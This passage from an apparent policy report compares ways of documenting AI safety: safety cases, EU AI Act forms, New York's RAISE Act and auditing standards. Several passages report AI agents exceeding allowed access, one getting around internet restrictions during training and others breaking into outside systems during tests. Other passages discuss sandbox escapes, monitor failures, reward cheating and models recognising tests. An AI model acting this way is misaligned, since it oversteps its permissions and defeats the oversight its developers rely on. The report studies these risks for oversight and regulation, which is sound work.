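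A safety case can be succinct and still give an auditor raw evidence by referring to longer records. The triage company could present its argument in five pages and keep the 2,000-line file where an auditor can open it. The effort spent on each branch should be proportionate to the risk, so a branch about sending urgent patients home needs far more evidence than one about how quickly the assistant's screen loads.

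### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sees problems with safety cases beyond poor execution. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2016) compares them with other ways of certifying dangerous systems, which differ in how officials reach a decision and what evidence they require. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* lists confirmation bias among her objections, since people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

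The triage company's results show how this could happen. Suppose 150 of the 2,000 urgent patients needed an interpreter. The nurses sent home 6 of them (4%), and the assistant would have sent home 15 (10%). For the other 1,850 patients, the nurses' rate was also 4% and the assistant's was 1.9%. A team trying to prove the main claim may stop at the overall result and never divide the patients this way, while a team trying to disprove it would look for such a group.

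This finding means the main claim could be false at some clinics. Only 7.5% of the urgent patients in the test needed an interpreter. At a clinic where more than about 26% of urgent patients need one, the assistant would send home a larger share of urgent patients than the nurses would, if both sets of rates held there. The groups are small, and chance may explain part of the gap, but installing the assistant at such a clinic without another test would be reckless.

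Others share Leveson's view. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research showing that producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists the bias as one of four common criticisms, along with a lack of guidance on writing effective arguments, dependence on the surrounding regulatory culture, and difficulty expressing confidence and uncertainty.

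MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a related danger, a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it safe. It cites the Nimrod case as an example. But Haddon-Cave recommended reforming safety cases rather than abolishing them, and thought they should aid thinking.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who study safety cases, consider confirmation bias a credible risk, but say some other objections rest on false premises, such as the belief that companies only ever write the case at the end of development. A team that starts early can still change the design when it finds a problem, so it has less reason to overlook one than a team that starts after the product is finished.

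A contributor to an email list for safety engineers gave a more direct reply in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*. The assessors he respected worked mostly with safety cases, and he saw no systematic bias in their work. Some companies presented the same material for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to regulators that require safety cases. He did see bias from weak rules, such as one that lets a company reuse old software if it has adequate documents on past use. This is one engineer's impression of his colleagues, and it concerns assessors more than the people who write safety cases.

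The objection is a persuasive warning about who gathers the evidence, but it also applies to system cards, because a developer choosing tests for a system card wants its product to look safe too. One advantage of a safety case is that it makes specific claims a critic can try to disprove. The triage company could pay a second team to argue that the assistant sends urgent patients home more often than nurses do, and attach that team's findings to the case. This would reduce the bias only if the second team had the same access to the records and had nothing to lose by succeeding.

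### Templates for AI safety cases

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) planned a series of projects to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than those that existed at the time, focusing on autonomy and loss of control. A sketch can serve as a template, providing the claims and the argument while a developer supplies the evidence for a particular model.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe into four categories. A developer could argue that the system is unable to cause one, that control measures would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The evidence a reviewer needs depends on the argument. An argument from inability requires tests of the system's capabilities, while an argument from trustworthiness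 requires evidence about how the system behaves when it could get away with misbehaving.

Barrett and colleagues examined an inability argument, and AISI researchers helped write a template for one about cyberattacks. In it, the developer starts with the ways someone could use the model to cause harm, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software. For each, the developer chooses test tasks that stand in for the real attack, explains how testers tried to get the model's best performance, and attaches the results.

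A reviewer can ask a specific question about each step. Even if all the tests are accurate, the developer may have missed a kind of attack, chosen tasks that the model finds harder than a real attack, or let the testers give up too soon. The argument also no longer holds once a model can do the tasks, and the developer then needs a different argument, not just more tests.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that companies building the most capable models should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It does not include downstream developers among these companies. If the triage company builds its assistant on another developer's model, it can't simply reuse that developer's safety case, because the context is different. For example, a safety case about preventing cyberattacks doesn't show whether the assistant can recognise a heart attack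 in a patient who complains of indigestion.

Anthropic's Risk Reports come close to public safety cases because they argue for a conclusion about catastrophic risk. However, readers of the redacted version can't trace every claim to its evidence. European rules also call for developers of the most capable models to explain to the AI Office why they consider the risks acceptable.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

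On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. An OpenAI agent had recently got around the company's internet restrictions during training. The proposal calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

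The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation. They apply only to reinforcement learning, not to later use inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. They recommend checking training tasks for flaws that reward cheating, attacking the company's sandboxes (isolated computing environments) to find weaknesses, and monitoring agents live with a system that can pause a run automatically. They also recommend tracking how often models recognise that they are being tested, and setting a level at which work stops.

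The recommendation most useful to an auditor may be to keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can alter afterwards. The transcripts are the lowest level of evidence in the safety case, and without such storage, an auditor who traced a claim about the agents' behaviour down to them could not be sure that they were complete.

The operating practices include written dissents, a direct remedy for confirmation bias in which staff imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain how. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz writes that the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would each have to approve a run. He would also like the board and technical staff to approve it. He thinks full adoption of the practices would put the industry far ahead of where it is, but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also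 wants an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it.

The guidelines are mostly a list of good practices, with no argument connecting them to a conclusion. In a safety case, the main claim might be that a particular run will not let the model harm anyone outside the company. The developer would then have to explain why the sandbox, the monitor and the model's training are together enough for that run.

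In such an argument, one safeguard can still work when another fails, so doubts about them combine differently than in the triage example, where every subclaim had to be true. Suppose a model escapes its sandbox in 5% of runs and the monitor stops working in 5% of runs. If the failures are unrelated, an undetected escape happens in only 0.25% of runs. If the same fault causes both, the rate could be as high as 5%. A reviewer therefore needs to know whether one fault could defeat both safeguards.

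OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company, which had earlier proposed safety cases, was using them by November. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before release. During research, the company relies heavily on sandboxes without live internet access, because it can't yet fully rely on the model's alignment. As the model gains access to more systems, the company relies less on sandboxes and more on alignment and other controls. The evidence has to change too, because a sandbox that held during training offers no protection when a customer runs the model on a laptop.

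OpenAI has also brought in outside assessors to complement its safety cases. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo Research will examine four claims, one of which is that "models have not attempted subversion during internal use". An assessor could check that claim against the company's logs, but the claim first needs a context that states which models and months it covers and what counts as an attempt.

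## How European Union rules give each recipient a different level of detail

An outside assessor checking a claim against a developer's logs needs far more detail than a customer buying access to the model. European Union rules are meant to meet both needs by specifying what each recipient gets, sometimes down to the number of words or digits.

The main law is the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. It sets duties for high-risk AI systems and for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their own products. In July 2025 the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which details how developers can meet the duties for these models. Signing it is voluntary, and according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, developers can also show compliance by other adequate means.

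Under the Code, the developer of one of the most capable models describes its architecture, the design of its neural network, at three levels.

| Document | Description of the architecture | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Model Documentation Form | A general description of about 20 words | Downstream providers, and the authorities on request |
| Model Report | A high-level description, with differences from the developer's other models | The AI Office, by the time of release |
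| Additional documentation | A detailed description | The AI Office, on request |

Suppose the company that makes the triage assistant wants to build it on such a model. From a twenty-word description, the company might learn that the model is a transformer, the usual design for language models, and that only part of the network is active for each word. That is enough for a customer who will send questions to the model over the internet. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, might need the detailed description to judge whether a change to the network had made the model's reasoning harder to monitor.

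### One form for three recipients

The 20-word entry is in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, drafted by a group led by Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani. Boxes beside each entry show whether it is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers.

Several numerical facts have two entries that differ in precision. These entries have the same boxes ticked in the fillable *Model Documentation Form* as in the version printed in the chapter.

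| Fact | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | At least two significant figures | One of eight ranges | One of eight ranges |
| Size of the training data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | Not included |
| Training time | Calendar days and days of hardware use | One of four ranges, such as 1–3 months | Not included |
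| Computation used in training | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Not included |
| Hardware and software needed to run the model | Not included | Not included | About 100 words each |

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a neural network. If a model has 73 billion of them, the AI Office can learn that figure, while national authorities and downstream providers learn only that it lies between 50 and 100 billion. A company that wants to run the model on its own machines can find the hardware requirements in the last row of the table. It doesn't need to estimate them from the parameter range, which is a poor guide because a model at the top needs about twice as much memory as one at the bottom.

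The precision of the computation figure also depends on the recipient's task. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary calculations). Suppose one model took 8 × 10²⁴ and another 1.2 × 10²⁵. Rounded to the nearest order of magnitude, both took 10²⁵, although only the second is above the threshold. The AI Office needs to distinguish them because stricter rules apply above the threshold. National authorities need the form mainly to check high-risk systems that one company has built on another's model, and the rounded figure is usually enough for that.

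In the Act itself, Annex XI lists what developers must document for the authorities, and Annex XII lists what they must give downstream providers. Both include the architecture and the number of parameters, and Annex XII doesn't mention a range, so a downstream provider could argue that the Act entitles it to the exact number. Oliver and Bommasani note that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the argument remains open, though few downstream providers would have a reason to make it. Downstream providers can also ask for anything else they need to understand the model's capabilities and limits or to comply with the Act, and the developer normally has 14 days to answer.

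Recipients also get their parts of the form at different times. Developers give downstream providers theirs without waiting for a request. The authorities receive theirs only when the AI Office asks, and each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only strictly necessary items. The AI Office therefore has a right to the most exact figures, but only once it has a reason to ask for them. This protects trade secrets, but officials can't use the form for screening because they have no collection of completed forms to search for unusual answers.

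The form's entries with a recommended length total about 3,000 words, of which downstream providers get about 1,100. OpenAI's system card for Astra is more than ten times as long as the form. Much of the difference comes from test results, which the form leaves out. An official can read 200 words on what the developer did to detect bias in the training data, but would have to ask for evidence that those methods worked.

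### The Model Report

Test results go into the Safety and Security Model Report. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code sets out the report's contents. Only companies that develop models with systemic risk write one, and the experts who drafted the rules assumed there would be 5 to 15 of them.

In its Model Report to the AI Office, the developer has to justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, so the report is an argument for a conclusion, like a safety case. The developer also has to state its safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Public system cards often omit these conditions, as Mowshowitz found with Anthropic's threshold for biological risk.

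The evidence includes all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. For each evaluation, the developer describes the tasks, the scoring and how testers tried to get the model's best performance. The developer also compares the scores with human baselines where they exist, and across model versions and test settings. These details cover most of what readers of system cards have found missing. The number of runs isn't specifically on the list, although elsewhere the chapter includes a large enough sample as one sign of a valid test. The AI Office should ask for the number of runs whenever a developer reports that a model never failed.

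Developers must also attach at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can help a reader understand a test, for example by showing whether the tasks resemble a real attack or whether the scorer counted a refusal as inability. But they are far too few to check a percentage. If the scorer made mistakes in 10% of runs, the chance of finding at least one among five samples would be 41%. With mistakes in 1% of runs, it would be about 5%.

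Even if all five samples were scored correctly, the 95% upper bound on the share of wrongly scored runs would be 45%. The AI Office can ask for a sufficiently large number of further samples, but it would also have to trust the developer to draw them at random. The developer could discard an unfavorable sample and draw again. The Office could guard against this by asking for a numbered list of all the runs and choosing the numbers itself.

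Developers must deliver the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. For the public, they publish a less detailed summary that describes the risk assessment and safeguards at a high level. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the safeguards if published. Developers have to publish this summary only if, and to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they make the first judgement about that.

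The full report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim report first. The interim report contains the justification for going ahead and any major changes in the risk landscape, but not the full evaluation results, which the AI Office might not receive until about three weeks after release.

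Developers of the most capable models must update the report at least every six months unless, for example, nothing relevant has changed or a more capable model is less than a month away. Each update has a version number, a date and a log of what changed and why. An auditor can therefore cite the exact version that supported a claim, which is harder with a system card that the developer corrects on a web page.

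### Detail in proportion to risk

The Code's general rule is that the greater the systemic risk at a given stage of the model's life, the more detail the developer should put into its documents and reports. A developer can write briefly about a risk that its model hardly affects and at length about one that is close to an unacceptable level. This resembles Haddon-Cave's principle that a safety case should be proportionate.

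Under this rule, a developer decides how much to write about a risk based on its own estimate of the risk's size, but the AI Office needs detail to check that estimate. A developer that wrongly believes its model is useless to hackers will write a short section on cyberattacks, which will make the mistake harder to find. The Code limits this problem by naming four risks that every developer of such a model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer that considers one of these risks small must still include it, but can still say too little about it.

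Small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger ones known as small mid-caps, may reduce the detail in their Model Reports "to the extent necessary" to reflect their size and capacity. This can conflict with the rule on risk, because a company with few employees can train a dangerous model if investors pay for the computing power. The AI Office can cite that wording to object to an unreasonably thin report. A small company could reasonably shorten its account of internal procedures, but it would have a much weaker case for omitting the results of a dangerous-capability test it had already run.

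Similarly, the detail in an incident report should be appropriate to the severity of the incident. The Code also has developers provide the detail over time, because they rarely understand an incident in the first few days. The deadline for the initial report depends on what the model caused or contributed to.

| Type of incident | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
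| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model and the developer's response. A root cause analysis, including the inputs and outputs that led to the harm, can follow later. The developer sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

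If a developer does not yet have some of the required information, it must say so in the report. This prevents the ambiguous gaps that NTIA criticised in public documents, because an investigator who reads "cause not yet known" knows to ask about the cause later.

### Files for authorities and instructions for users

For high-risk AI systems, the Act sets separate rules for what a provider shows the authorities and what it tells the organisations that use the system. The X-ray model would normally count as high-risk because it is a medical device that needs outside certification.

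Article 11 of the Act requires the company to draw up technical documentation before it sells the system. This documentation must show that the system complies and give national authorities and certification bodies the information they need in a clear and comprehensive form. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, including the system's purpose, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the training data, the testing, human oversight and the plan for monitoring the system after sale.

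Annex IV requires two items that would have mattered to the regulator who saw only the 94% average. The company must report the system's accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom hospitals will use it, including group B's 76%. It must also include test logs and test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. An official could use these to recalculate the 76%, which is impossible with most model cards.

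The Act also lets an authority demand the source code, but only when it needs the code to assess compliance and has exhausted tests and checks based on the data and documentation, or found them insufficient. This restriction seems right for the X-ray model, since reading a few thousand lines of code would be a slow way to learn that the model performs badly on group B.

The hospital receives instructions for use under Article 13. These must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", which may be difficult to achieve all at once. They cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks, human oversight and maintenance. They include its performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", a condition that Annex IV doesn't attach to the same information. Giving radiologists only one figure because they are busy would be hard to defend here, since a hospital that mostly treats patients from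 group B needs the 76% at least as much as the regulator does.

Small and medium-sized companies may provide the Annex IV information in a simplified manner, using a form that the Commission must produce and certification bodies must accept. They can simplify how they present each item but still have to cover all of them, so in this report's terms they can reduce resolution or depth but should keep the scope. In November 2025, the Commission proposed extending this option to small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 employees, as part of a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus.

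The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, and its main effect on these files is to delay them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. The duties for general-purpose models already apply.

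The delay may be permanent for some systems. Legal 500 notes that a system already on the market before the relevant date comes under these duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the X-ray company started selling its model to private hospitals in July 2028 and never changed the design significantly, it might never have to write an Annex IV file. The company would still need technical documentation under the EU's medical device rules, but a recruitment tool in the same position might have no comparable file for an inspector to read.

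### The public summary of training data

Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. Recital 107, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". The *EU explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content* repeats the recital's example, in which a developer lists the main datasets and describes its other sources in a narrative.

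The summary's intended readers include copyright holders who want to enforce their rights. Under the Commission's template, developers list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content scraped, and small companies give a shorter list. A large newspaper could probably find its website on the list, but a photographer with a small site would probably learn only that the developer had scraped the web. The summary therefore helps large rights holders much more than small ones, although both have the same rights.

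An exact list of every page would help the photographer more, but only with a search tool, since nobody could read several billion addresses. The list would also reveal more about how the developer selects its data. The Commission chose a compromise between these interests that favors the photographer least.

### An explanation for the person affected

People who are refused a loan or a contract need a different kind of document from any of these. In February 2025 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, decided what they can demand under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet suggested that she could not afford it. The regulation entitled her to "meaningful information about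 the logic involved", and the court had to interpret that phrase.

The Court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her personal data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise, intelligible and easy to access. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her personal data would have led to a different result.

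People subject to automated decisions have a right to give their point of view and contest the decision, so they need an explanation they can use to do that. Suppose an agency gave a customer a score of 480, when the pass mark was 520, and a late payment had lowered her score by 60 points. If the agency tells her that she would have scored 540 without the late payment, she can check whether she really paid late. A formula with 300 variables contains the same fact, but she would need expert help to find it. An auditor checking whether the agency treats all its customers alike would prefer the formula, because it covers every customer rather than just one.

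A short explanation like this also lets the agency choose which factors she sees. Suppose her postcode had lowered her score by another 50 points. Without that deduction, she would have scored 530 and also passed. If the agency mentions only the late payment, its explanation is true but leaves out the factor she might most want to challenge. "The principles actually applied" should include the postcode, but she couldn't tell from the explanation alone that it was missing.

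Dun & Bradstreet had relied on the protection of trade secrets. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. A national law can't deny access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake.

The Code and the ruling differ in who decides what to withhold. Under the Code, a developer preparing the public summary of its Model Report makes the first decision about which passages are commercially sensitive. Under the ruling, a company can still claim that material is sensitive, but an independent body reads the disputed material and decides. This procedure suits one customer's complaint better than a published document, because an authority would need a lot of time to review every deletion from every summary.

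### What the Commission has requested

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties did. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the AI Office can request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Mätzler's firm represents model providers and 29 August was a Saturday. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, posted about the requests on LinkedIn that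 weekend, according to Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that she told the news site this was the first use of the new powers.

According to Mondaq, one set of requests asked about security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The immediate problem there was a missing document, which the AI Office could identify without judging whether a summary was detailed enough, and that may be one reason it started with those companies.

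Each request must state what information the AI Office wants and why, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. By contrast, leaving something out of an ordinary system card usually breaks no law. If the replies are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself.

The requests about safety followed incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post summarising a Euronews report, says that the AI Office wrote to the two companies after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act covered the incidents.

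ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November, after the companies had answered earlier questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen said that companies had reported incidents as required, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said that requests for information were the usual first step and that formal investigations could follow.

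Even excellent reports on individual incidents could have left this gap. A report with a full chain of events and a root-cause analysis is detailed, but it covers only one incident. Answering Virkkunen's questions required information about many incidents, with little detail on each. A table with one line per incident, giving the date, model and country, would have answered most of them. Under the Code, developers should report patterns connected to a serious incident, including data on near misses, but they don't have to provide a regular list of everything that has gone wrong.

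Virkkunen also said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. This causes some of the gap, and more detailed reports can't correct it, because a developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

### Checking that the versions agree

If each recipient gets a different version, the versions may contradict each other. A downstream provider sees its own part of the form and whatever is public, so it can't tell whether the developer told the AI Office something else. The AI Office can obtain every version, so it is better placed to compare them than anyone else outside the developer, but the Code doesn't require it to. Developers have to control the quality and integrity of their documentation, but relying on this duty leaves the comparison to the party that gains most from a flattering public version.

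An official can easily see that 73 billion parameters fall between 50 and 100 billion, but prose descriptions are harder to compare. Suppose a full report states that safeguards stopped 99% of single attempts to misuse a model but only 60% of attackers who kept trying for a day. A public summary that calls the safeguards "effective in testing" does not clearly contradict the report, yet it would give a customer a very different impression from the one the AI Office gets from the full report.

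The public summary can also become outdated. A developer must send the AI Office an updated Model Report within five business days of approving it, but the Code sets no deadline for updating the summary. Printing the report's version number on the summary would at least let the AI Office identify outdated summaries. A date alone would give the public some help.

People outside the AI Office may notice contradictions first. Downstream providers see how a model behaves in products, and a developer's employees may have read both versions. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for downstream providers, a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool. According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, confidentiality measures cover all submissions through the complaint and whistleblower tools.

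It is also unclear whether the AI Office has enough people to use what it receives. If 15 developers each sent two reports a year as long as the Astra card, one official could read all 30 in about 80 hours, but checking them would take much longer. The Code treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate time for a team to evaluate most systemic risks. At that rate, a team would need 80 business days to repeat one evaluation for each of the four named risks on a single model, and 1,200 business days, or more than five years' work, to do the same for 15 models.

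The AI Office could instead repeat a few results, as an auditor samples branches of a safety case, but it would still need specialists to recognise which results looked doubtful. The chairs who drafted the European Commission's safety chapter praised the Office's staff when they published the chapter in July 2025, but said there were too few of them. They wanted 100 people in its AI safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole, with higher pay and faster recruitment for technical experts. They also warned that nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI.

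The Commission has since added some expertise. Verdict reports that a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and national authorities, and that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is lead scientific adviser. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a meeting on 16 November at which the AI Office presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The Commission is also building secure test environments so it doesn't have to rely only on what developers tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

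These test environments may be more useful than a longer Model Report. If the AI Office doubts a developer's claim that a model never attacks a forbidden target, another 50 pages would only add more evidence from the developer. The AI Office could get an independent result from a few hundred runs of its own, provided it could test the same model version under the conditions described in the report.

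## Tests of sufficient detail in United States law and in professional standards

The EU's Code lists, item by item, much of what a record of a developer's test should contain so that someone else can repeat the test. American laws and professional standards more often describe a reader, and treat a record as detailed enough if that reader could use it for a particular purpose, such as repeating the test or understanding how someone reached the conclusion. The same record can therefore be detailed enough for one of these readers but not for another.

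Suppose a developer has promised to add safeguards before releasing a model if it breaks into a simulated water utility in at least 3% of attempts. The developer builds 40 simulated networks and has the model attack each ten times. An automated grader counts 14 successes in the 400 runs, or 3.5%. An employee then reviews the 14 and rejects eight because they relied on faults in the simulation that no real network would have. That leaves six successes, or 1.5%, and the developer releases the model without the safeguards.

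The developer keeps the test software, the exact model version, the settings, the instructions to the model, the rule for rejecting successes and the logs of all 400 runs. It doesn't record who reviewed the 14 successes, why each of the eight failed the review, or that nobody was defending the simulated networks.

### Repeating the test: New York's RAISE Act

New York came close to making reperformance a legal standard. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covers frontier models, which it defines mainly by the large amount of computing power used to train them. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version that the legislature passed, required large developers to record their tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure" and to keep these records for as long as the model was in use,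 plus five years.

The water-utility record would pass because another laboratory with access to the model could run the same software and apply the same rule for rejecting successes. That laboratory shouldn't expect exactly six successes, though. If the model's true success rate is 1.5% and the runs are independent, two tests of 400 runs will differ by six or more successes about one time in nine. A repeat could produce 12 successes, which is exactly 3% and enough to require the safeguards. The clause required only that others be able to repeat the procedure, so a different result would not have put the developer in breach.

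The 2025 version of the Act required test records that third parties could use, but gave no third party a right to see them. The attorney general could ask for the developer's safety protocol, a document describing its safeguards and testing procedures, but the Act didn't mention access to the test records. The bill as introduced in the New York State Assembly would have let an independent auditor see these records as part of a yearly compliance audit with access to unredacted material, but legislators removed the audit before they passed the bill.

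In 2026 the New York State Senate's amending law, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also removed the replication clause. It repealed the whole article and replaced it with one that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | As introduced | As passed in 2025 | As amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test records | Enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure | The same, but only for assessments that the Act or the developer's protocol required | No equivalent duty |
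| The developer's own safety rules | Specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer followed them | Must describe the testing procedure "in detail" | Must describe "in detail" how the developer handles ten subjects |
| Annual independent audit | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | 5% of the cost of the computing power used in training | $10 million | $1 million |

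Governor Kathy Hochul signed the 2025 bill on the understanding that the legislature would change it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected in her memorandum that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendments brought New York's law close to California's.

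Her objection partly holds for the replication clause, which didn't specify the third party's skills or equipment. A university department may be unable to repeat a test that needs thousands of specialised chips, however well the developer describes it. But legislators could have solved this by defining the third party, for example as a laboratory with comparable equipment and access to the same model. New York may still return to the question, because the amended Act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can consider further reporting or publication requirements.

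### Understanding the record: auditors and banks

Financial auditors have to document their work so that someone else can review it. International Standard on Auditing 230, used in much of the world, requires a file that would enable "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the audit," to understand the procedures, evidence, results and significant judgements. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States, sets nearly the same test for those audits in its standard AS 1215. AS 1215 also requires the file to show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when.

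These standards govern the auditor's file, not the client's documents, but applying their test to the water-utility record reveals a fault that replication would miss. The most important judgement was the rejection of eight successes, because it took the result from above the developer's threshold to below it. A newcomer can see that the number of successes fell from 14 to six and can read the general rule, but can't tell why the reviewer thought the rule applied in each case.

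An auditor could resolve this by reading eight logs instead of 400, because the result would reach 3% only if at least six of the eight rejections were wrong. A one-sentence explanation of each rejection, with the reviewer's name and the date, would have made this even quicker.

The developer might offer to have the reviewer explain the decisions in person. Under both auditing standards, a spoken explanation can clarify what the file contains but can't replace missing documentation. The rule makes sense for AI tests too, because the reviewer may have changed jobs or forgotten the details by the time an investigator asks.

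The phrase "experienced auditor" also limits what the file must explain, because the writer can assume that the reader knows how audits work and understands the client's industry. The equivalent reader for the record of an AI test is harder to identify. An accountant might notice the missing reasons but be unable to judge whether a break-in relied on a fault in the simulation, while a security researcher could judge that but might not ask who had approved the final count. The record should probably be clear to a small team with both skills.

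In SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on the risks of using models, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks for documentation detailed enough that "parties unfamiliar with a model" could understand how it operates, its limitations and its key assumptions. The regulators had in mind models such as those that estimate credit losses, and the readers might include a bank's managers as well as its statisticians.

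This test exposes a different omission in the water-utility record, which doesn't say that the simulated networks had no defenders. A security specialist who opened the test software would soon realise this, but a manager reading the 1.5% figure would not, and might take it as the chance of a successful attack on a working utility, where staff could notice the intruder and disconnect the system. Even with a complete set of logs, the record needs a sentence stating this assumption, because logs show what happened in the simulation but not how the simulation differs from the real world.

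### Detail according to possible harm: medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects more documentation for medical device software that could cause more harm. Its 2023 guidance for companies seeking approval of such software sets two levels of documentation, basic and enhanced. The enhanced level applies if a failure or flaw in the software could create a hazardous situation with a probable risk of death or serious injury to a patient, a user or anyone else nearby. The basic level applies in all other cases. The guidance is not legally binding, but it describes what the FDA expects to receive.

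| Subject | Basic documentation | Enhanced documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the whole system | Full test plan and report | Full test plan and report |
| Tests of separate components and of how they work together | Summary | Full test plans and reports |
| Detailed software design | Kept by the company | Submitted to the FDA |
| Management of versions and maintenance | Summary | Complete plans |

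For the last subject, a company can instead declare that it follows a recognised standard.

The X-ray model would probably need enhanced documentation because a missed disease could kill a patient. Reviewers at both levels learn how the whole system performed. The enhanced level mostly adds depth, letting them also check the parts that produced the result. For example, they could see whether the company had tested the component that rejects dark images separately from the one that looks for disease.

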